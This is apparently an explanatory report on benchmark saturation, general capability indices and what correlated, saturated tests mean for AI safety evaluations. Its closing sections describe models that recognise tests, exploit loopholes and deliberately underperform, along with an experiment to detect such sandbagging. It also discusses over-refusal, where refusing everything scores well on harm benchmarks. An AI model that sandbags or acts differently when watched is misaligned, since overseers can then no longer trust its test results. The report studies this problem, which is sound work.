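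Single benchmarks usually predicted less of the variance than the index did. GPQA Diamond scores predicted 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. Newer models tend to do better on both METR's measure and the index, so some of the index's 85% would appear between any two measures that improved steadily over the same years.

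Epoch AI also finds a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks. A high correlation is expected because the benchmarks' scores go into the index, but for one benchmark it was only 0.46.

### What the index hides

A model's index value can be a poor guide to how well the model does a particular kind of work. In 2025, given the misfits described earlier, the index would have underrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the coding tasks on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini models for the image tasks on GeoBench. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being excellent in its own field.

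Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general one, it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The separate indices recover some of the detail that a single score hides, but only in fields with enough benchmarks.

The way researchers divide up tests also affects a capability score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles the weight of its questions without adding new information. For example, if a simplified index averages the capability implied by each test, three tests that imply 150, 150 and 156 give 152. Splitting the third test into two halves that each imply 156 raises the average to 153.

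Separate benchmarks that test nearly the same skill cause a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI's equation treats a model's deviations from its expected scores on different benchmarks as independent after accounting for capability. But a model that is unusually good at coding will probably beat its expected score on every coding test. The index would then count one strength several times, and the model's interval would be too narrow.

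The index also depends on which tests exist and which models have taken them, so old values shift with each re-estimate. Ho and colleagues think their 38 benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Some developers also train for well-known benchmarks more aggressively than others. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this among open-weight models, so the index may understate how far they lag behind closed ones.

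### Separating size from ability

Ryan Kearns proposed one alternative, the structured capabilities model, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns thought factor analysis was treating model size as an ability, since larger models score higher on almost everything. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on nineteen tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. When researchers chose the tasks for that collection, no language model had beaten the average human rater on them. The tasks include spotting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects, and identifying the shape that a piece of drawing code produces.

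An ordinary factor model explains each score by a few hidden factors plus an error. Kearns made each factor depend on the model's size:

factor = w × log(size) + remainder

The weight, w, measures how strongly size affects that factor. Kearns also corrected the scores for guessing and stretched the ends of the scale, so that they could follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases.

An ordinary factor model with uncorrected scores produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The new model produced two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%, and a third, which explained 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on logic and sarcasm, and the third on tasks with many steps. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was illusory and mostly reflected size.

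But another of Kearns's results casts doubt on that conclusion. When Kearns used the corrected scores without adjusting for size, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with the adjustment. So the correction for guessing and the S-shaped curve apparently split the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size. Size also still predicted the three new factors fairly well, accounting for 38% to 55% of the variance in each.

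Kearns then tested whether the new factors could predict scores on a task left out of the fitting. For each of the nineteen tasks, Kearns fitted the factors on the other eighteen, learned how they related to the left-out task from the 80% of models that did worst on it, and predicted the scores of the best 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The improvement over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task about the order of events.

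Taking model size into account is still useful because it shows how much of the agreement between tests remains among models of similar size. When Kearns did this for the nineteen tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which raises the effective number of independent tasks from 1.5 to 2.0.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, chose 18 kinds of demand in advance and rated questions by the level of each demand, instead of looking for abilities in the scores. Their method is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

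Eleven of the demands are general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five are areas of knowledge, one is how unusual the question is, and one is how long a competent person would take to answer it. For each demand, Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric with levels from 0 to 5 and above, and three example questions for each level. A question about a story character's false belief might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

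Researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people. They then ran 15 language models on all the questions.

A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Making the test harder by including each level-5 question 500 times would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either, though it can change a factor or an index value.

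The ratings can also predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested it on pairs of questions, one the model got right and one it got wrong, and checked how often it gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success. It did so 84% of the time on familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and using only the model's average score would be no better, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

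Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives the accuracy of its forecasts as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o, even on unfamiliar tasks. That figure probably comes from the 2025 version of the study, where GPT-4o scored 0.88 on familiar tasks. The score doesn't measure the share of correct forecasts, and it fell to 0.85 on new tasks.

The ratings also show that benchmarks often don't match their descriptions. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks was said to measure with those it measured by the team's own criteria. For nine of the benchmarks, the two lists had no abilities in common. Tests described as measuring reasoning also differ greatly in how much of it they require. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on the less demanding ones and below 15% on the harder ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen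 tasks* (2026) says this explains why some studies conclude that AI can reason and others that it can't.

The 18 scales aren't fully independent measurements. Most correlations between the ratings are low or moderate, but two are above 0.8, and six of the ratings predicted success almost as well as all 18. The choice of scales also depends on human judgement, and the first version covers only text.

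Zhou and colleagues say the scales cannot saturate, because anyone can add a higher level. But the existing questions can still become too easy. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, got 84% of them right, and the best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so estimates of their abilities above that level are extrapolations. To measure the leading models of late 2026, people would have to write much harder questions.

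### Scoring models on a human profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper tests for this using ten broad abilities drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

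| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but the rows are more informative. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. Most AI benchmarks don't test that ability, because a model can answer each question without remembering the last one. Testing a set of abilities chosen in advance can therefore reveal a gap that a collection of popular benchmarks would miss.

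The total depends on how the ten scores are combined. Adding points lets strength in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the scores and taken the tenth root, both models would have scored zero. Their equal weights reflect a preference for breadth, not a finding about which abilities matter most.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI can automate. They wrote a list of tasks for people to check by hand rather than a fixed dataset, so scoring a new model takes more effort than running a benchmark. They scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the zero for memory may now be out of date. The gains on Epoch AI's board game between July and October 2026 suggest that newer models can at least learn from their own notes, but that game tests only a small part of memory as the definition describes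 it.

### Is the common factor intelligence?

Researchers disagree about what the shared part of benchmark scores means. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test and says it is meant to measure a broad capability that helps with many tasks. Ilić and Gignac also found a general factor, but asked whether it showed intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. Kearns thinks the factor is mostly a proxy for model size. It could also reflect breadth of training, because a developer that trains its model for more kinds of work will raise more of its scores.

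Model size explained only 47% of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor, and the tasks still correlated at 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. The factor could still be an ability despite its link with size, because being larger may be what makes models better at most tasks.

Broad training probably isn't the whole explanation either, at least for small models, because benchmark results agreed more after Zhang and colleagues gave those models the same practice.

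The ADeLe Team has a more basic objection to reading the factor as general intelligence. Factor analysis finds only abilities that differ between the models in the sample, so it misses any ability that every model has or that none has. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, so comparing their scores could not reveal that this ability exists. Human abilities are stable enough for psychologists to study the same differences for decades, but a new generation of models can make a factor appear or disappear within months.

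The common factor may be a good measure of how models differ from each other, but it can't measure everything that intelligence requires, because it doesn't reflect gaps that all the models share.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others, although the ADeLe Team also argues that it is inconsistent to believe both. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 on planning a journey. Each model is jagged, since it scores 60 points higher in mathematics, but one number per model is enough to describe how the three differ.

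### Generality without a hidden trait

Dhar and colleagues think evaluators should stop looking for intelligence behind the scores. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

generality = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how often each task comes up. Under this definition, a model is general if it does well on many tasks, whether because of a hidden ability or for any other reason.

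Dhar and colleagues illustrate the point with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The third tries to give a robot a general athletic intelligence, but no single set of abilities can satisfy the sports' conflicting demands. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without assuming a common ability, but it doesn't rule out such an ability, because they stipulate that the third robot fails.

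There is also evidence that tests of intelligence can be poor guides to usefulness. Models that did better on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, were not always the ones people preferred on LMArena, a site where users compare answers. This is a good reason not to rely on one puzzle test, but a weaker reason to doubt an index of 41 benchmarks, which is meant to average out the oddities of each.

Dhar and colleagues answer the objection that intelligence is real by arguing that overlapping tasks could produce the same correlations, much as Thomson argued about people in 1916. If so, a hidden trait adds nothing to the evaluation. They are right if the aim is only to describe performance. The Epoch Capabilities Index can predict time horizons whether its one number stands for a cause or only summarises the scores. But the cause matters for predicting performance on a kind of task that no benchmark covers,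 or the effects of changes in training. A shared ability should carry over to the new task, but separate preparation for each old task might not.

Dhar and colleagues accept that an average isn't enough, because two models with the same average can fail on very different tasks. They add a second measure, based on a curve of success against difficulty. The more widely a model's successes are spread along the difficulty scale, the less general it counts as. This measure makes sense only for comparing models with about the same overall capability. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 4. The second can do everything the first can and more, but it counts as less general because its successes cover a wider range.

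The definition also requires someone to choose Q, the mix of tasks. Suppose one model scores 90% on coding tasks and 50% on office tasks, and another scores 70% on both. If half the tasks are coding, the two tie at 70%. If three quarters are coding, the first model leads by 80% to 70%, and if only a quarter are, it trails by 60% to 70%. The definition avoids an argument about intelligence because it doesn't assume a hidden trait, but the ranking still depends on which tasks people count.

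## What does simultaneous saturation mean for safety testing?

Simultaneous saturation causes two problems for safety testing. Developers use some tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and if one release saturates several of them, developers lose all of that evidence at once. Other tests are meant to measure how safely a model behaves, but some of these mostly track general capability, so their scores can rise without any work on safety.

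### Losing several tests at once

A hard test can help rule out danger, because a model that can't do the steps a dangerous project requires probably can't do the project. A model that passes the test may still fail at the project, so a saturated test doesn't show that the model is dangerous. But it no longer gives any reason to think the model is safe.

Relying on several tests gives a developer less protection against losing all of this evidence when models' scores on the tests are correlated. Suppose there are five tests, and the next model has a 30% chance of saturating each one. If the results are independent, the chance that it saturates all five is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If the results follow bell curves and correlate at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found between models' scores, the chance is about one in nine. The chance that it saturates none of them also rises, from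 17% to about 47%.

Anthropic can no longer rely on one such set of tests. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model crosses one of them if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic used to give models a set of automated research tasks and treat failure as evidence that they were below this threshold. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that the model beat the top human performance thresholds on every task, as the models just before it had, so the tasks no longer provide evidence that a model is below the policy's threshold.

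One task measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 190-fold with the standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one, so whether it passed the 200-fold threshold depended on the harness.

Anthropic turned to trends in general capability, which it calls "highly noisy and backward-looking", and to reports from its own staff, which it calls "inherently subjective". If models are improving no faster than before, AI can't be greatly speeding up AI development. But Mythos Preview improved more than the earlier trend predicted. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research, and judged the model below the threshold, though with less confidence than before.

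The staff reports are also limited evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that, with most of the autonomy tests saturated, the company had based its judgement about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One of them never directly put the model's chance of soon being able to replace a junior researcher below 50%. The employees may also share blind spots, because they use the same model for similar work.

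By November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, had rejected Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 is still below this threshold. He cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes the doubling Anthropic gave as an example in April, though the company has since updated the threshold, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026).

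Developers can sometimes replace a saturated test with a harder one, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. This is easier in cybersecurity, where a computer can check whether an attack works, than in biology, where nobody can safely test a finished weapon.

### Experts instead of automated tests

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

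By April 2026, automated tests gave little reassurance even about known weapons. Anthropic had dropped the biology tests that Claude Opus 4.5 saturated. Four tests remained for CB-1, the company's category for known chemical and biological weapons, and Mythos Preview passed the threshold on three. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80, and 0.574 on questions about virology images, where experts averaged 0.221. It showed a clear weakness only on the fourth, which tested whether it could evade DNA suppliers' screening.

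For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on people. More than a dozen specialists rated how much Mythos Preview would help someone develop a weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. If a third of them had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a sign of CB-2 ability. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders found technical gaps in even the best plans.

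A trial on a known virus shows that this kind of evidence is useful but takes many hours of work to collect. Biologists each had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, which graders checked for 18 critical mistakes. Those using Mythos Preview made 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was fewer than 1.8, so the trial could still measure a lot of improvement. But the Mythos Preview group had only 12 people, and even a group that small could need up to 192 hours of work in total. The Opus 4.5 group may have made fewer mistakes than the Opus 4.6 group by chance, or because it had four days to finish instead of three.

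Anthropic became less sure of its CB-2 judgements over the following months. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, it put the model below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In its September system card, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 too, "with some uncertainty".

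The April and September judgements used slightly different thresholds. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading of its policy, many models already gave "significant help" to people developing new weapons. It updated the wording in August, and in September described the CB-2 threshold as functionally replacing rare expert talent.

### Would these trials catch a sudden jump?

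In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that the company's method would catch a step change in advance. Each new model is a modest improvement on the last, so each release looks tolerable. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' usual failures, and the danger will rise suddenly. A trial shows what participants achieved with the methods they tried, so it could easily miss a better method discovered later.

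He also asks what result would have put the model over the threshold. The results he quotes from Anthropic's card are mixed. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. It is unclear how much time saved, or how high a feasibility score, would count as crossing the threshold.

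Saturated tests have already hidden a large difference between two models' cybersecurity abilities. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing working attacks, but many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to saturated. Some early comparisons also used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, which actually was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's August risk report lists possible sudden changes in relevant abilities with scale as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

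Safeguards can reduce the harm from a mistaken judgement. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Of the 5.2 models, Fable is available to the public with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail when the matching protections are already in place. That is reasonable if the protections work, but the case for safety then depends more on tests of the safeguards and less on tests of the model's ability.

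### Safety scores that follow capability

Tests of how safely a model behaves have a different weakness, which is that a larger model may score higher simply because it is better at answering questions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this was. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They standardised the scores of 26 chat models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, on 12 capability benchmarks. The first principal component captured about 71% of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark oriented so that a higher score meant safer.

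| What a high score means | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognises everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers hard science questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treats groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Has confidence that matches its accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20, with accuracy on MMLU |
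| Resists human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Avoids harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The first four tests in the table correlated with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlated with each other, which was 0.675 on average. GPQA and QuALITY count as safety benchmarks here because researchers use them to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. WMDP's strong negative correlation is unsurprising, since models score higher on it by not knowing things.

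Ren and colleagues show that even the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. It equals the calibration error plus a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so the score can improve even when calibration does not.

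Suppose one model gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and always assigns its answers 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model gets 95% right but always assigns 85% confidence. Its Brier score is about 0.06, the sum of its calibration error, 0.10² = 0.01, and a term that depends only on accuracy, 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so the second model does better despite its worse calibration. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with MMLU accuracy at 0.955.

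Google DeepMind has reported BBQ Disambiguated as a safety metric, although its scores correlated with capability at 0.77. BBQ includes these questions, whose answers are clear from the text, as a comparison for its test of bias.

A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant. People benefit when models repeat fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause. The objection is that the improvement would probably have come with a larger model anyway, so it can't be credited to safety research.

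The weak correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.64, and the top of that range is close to the average correlation between capability tests. The models were from 2024 or earlier and varied greatly in size, which tends to strengthen correlations, so the correlations for today's leading models could be quite different.

### Eight safety tests, three factors

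Safety benchmarks agree with each other much less than capability benchmarks do. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight benchmarks with a total of 5,255 questions. Item response theory estimates a model's ability from its answers to individual questions. It uses the same curve as Ho and colleagues' score equation, but with a difficulty and a slope for each question instead of each benchmark. Here the curve gives the chance of a safe answer, which is whatever the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request or answering truthfully. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

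They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but almost none (0.01) with truthfulness. The third factor is less certain, because a two-factor model did better on one statistical criterion. But every method they tried rejected a single safety ability.

Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and abilities on it correlate negatively with those on the other two (−0.67 to −0.77). A model that refused everything would score 100% on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. A model that scored 70%, 70% and 60% would have the same average but be far more useful.

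The average correlation across all eight benchmarks was only 0.10. By the formula for the effective number of benchmarks, averaging them is like averaging nearly five independent tests, though this is partly because opposite tendencies cancel out.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared safety benchmarks only with each other, so they didn't directly check the 2024 correlations with capability, but the two sets of results are consistent. If truthfulness still rises with capability, its near-zero correlation with refusal strictness suggests that more capable models don't reliably refuse harmful requests more often. Ren and colleagues also found no tendency for more capable models to resist jailbreaks better.

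A broad gain in capability can't count as a broad gain in safety. In the 2024 data, more capable models avoided more misconceptions, but they were also more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon. A developer could publish a table of rising safety scores by choosing only safety benchmarks on which more capable models score better.

Comparing models of similar capability is fairer. Suppose earlier models gained 10 points on a truthfulness test for each unit of capability. If a new model is 1.5 units more capable and scores 20 points higher, capability accounts for about 15 of those points. The other five might come from safety work or training on similar questions. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which would at least show when this adjustment matters.

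### Behaviour in tests and in real use

Even a test that measures the right thing may not show how a model behaves outside the test. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. More models can now distinguish a test from real use, and more exploit loopholes in the tests. As a result, testing could miss dangerous abilities. In 2025, several companies already added safeguards to new models because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

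Saturation makes a high score on a dangerous-capability test hard to interpret, because the model may still be unable to do the real task. If a model can recognise tests, a low score is hard to interpret too, because the model may be deliberately underperforming. A model that does this could distort many results at once, because the same model takes every test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to catch models that behave differently in tests. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for unlikely patterns in their answers, such as passing hard questions while failing easy ones. When a model changed its behaviour on only some questions, this method caught at least 80% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When a model changed its behaviour on every question, the method caught only 35% of cases, but comparing the model's ability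 with an earlier estimate caught 84%.

The second check needs an earlier result from when the model was behaving normally, which would not exist if the model had always recognised tests. The models in the experiment were also following a simple instruction, and a model trained to evade detection might be much harder to catch.
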